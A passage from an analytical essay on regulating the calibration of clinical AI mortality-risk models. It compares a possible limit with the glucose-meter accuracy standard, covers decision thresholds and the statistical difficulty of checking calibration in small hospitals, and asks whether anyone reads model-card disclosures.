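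| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | An aim without a measure | None | Uncertainty, usually in words | "I don't know" | None |
| MedGemma model card | None | Duty of the developer who uses the model | None | None | None |

The numbers in these texts do not limit miscalibration. The cardiac arrest rating limits how often a clinical sign may be wrong, but a display could still show a 60% risk of death for a group of patients of whom 30% die.

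### The case for a binding limit

A regulator could set a maximum calibration error for any system that shows doctors or families a probability of death. Developers can now choose their own metrics, so a company whose model ranks patients well but overstates their risk will naturally advertise its AUROC, which measures only the ranking. A limit would require the company to measure calibration and would let hospitals compare products.

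Other medical measurements already have numerical standards. The current international standard for home blood glucose meters, ISO 15197:2013, requires 95% of readings to fall within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory result when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at higher levels. An inaccurate reading can lead a patient to inject the wrong dose of insulin, and an inaccurate estimate of the risk of death can do at least as much harm.

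The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can retest the same drop of blood with a better instrument, but no instrument can measure one patient's risk of dying. Regulators could test only whether the predicted risks are right on average for a group, and a model that gives every patient the hospital's average death rate would pass. They would therefore have to combine any limit with a test of how well the model distinguishes higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

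### Tolerances depend on the decision

A single limit would also be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. With a maximum expected calibration error of 5 percentage points, a model that gives every patient a 7% risk would pass on a ward where 3% die, although it overstates the risk more than twofold. The same limit would reject a model that gives a group of patients 68% when 60% die, although a family would probably reach the same decision with either number. A limit on the ratio of observed to expected deaths would instead be too strict at low risks, because it would reject a model that states 0.2% when the true rate is 0.1%.

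The glucose standard combines an absolute tolerance for low values with a relative one for high values. A similar rule would help with risk estimates, but it would not account for the decision threshold, which determines whether an overestimate changes a patient's care.

Regulators could instead require a developer to name the decision and its threshold, then show that the observed death rate is above the threshold among flagged patients and below it among the rest. Hoessly derived these conditions, which don't require a universal tolerance for calibration error. But they work only for alerts and other yes-or-no decisions. A family that wants to know the chance of survival has no agreed threshold, so the estimate they receive has to be accurate.

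### Small hospitals

Any such limit is hard to check in a small hospital, which has few deaths to compare with a model's predictions. For example, an intensive care unit might have 400 patients a year, of whom 5% die on average, and a rule might require observed deaths to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the number predicted. A perfectly calibrated model would predict 20 deaths and pass if 16 to 25 patients died. It would fail by chance in about one year in four. A model that predicts 20 deaths when the true rate would produce only 14 on average should fail, but it would pass in about one year in three.

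With four years of data, the perfect model would fail only about 4% of the time, but by then treatments, staff and record-keeping may all have changed. Developers could pool results from many hospitals to measure calibration precisely for the average hospital. However, this would not reveal that the model's estimates are too high in one hospital and too low in another, which is how calibration usually fails. The burden of proof therefore makes a large difference. If hospitals could use only models that had demonstrably passed on their own patients, small hospitals could use almost none. If they had to stop using a model only after a clear failure, small hospitals would rarely detect one.

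Annual tests against a limit, run in hospitals already using the models, could also penalise a model that prompts life-saving care and pass one whose predictions of death are self-fulfilling. Testing on records from before a model was introduced avoids this distortion, but those records include earlier doctors' decisions to stop treatment, and they become outdated.

### Whether anyone reads the disclosures

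The alternative to a limit is more disclosure, and the objection is that busy staff, such as a nurse with a full waiting room, will not read a model card. The FDA warns against "information overload" and recommends putting the most relevant information first. A calibration plot would not help most families either, since many surrogates misinterpret even a single percentage.

People other than bedside staff can also use a model card. A hospital committee can read it once, before buying the model, and outside researchers can use it to decide what to test. The Michigan team's validation of the Epic sepsis model mattered partly because it could be compared with a published claim. "Lack of demonstrated clinical utility" is a weak reason for abolishing model cards if it means only that doctors do not consult them during treatment. It would be a stronger reason if purchasing committees ignored them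 too.

If nobody reads disclosures, that is also a reason to set a limit. A warning about poor calibration protects a patient only if someone sees it and acts on it, while the accuracy standard for glucose meters benefits even patients who have never heard of it.
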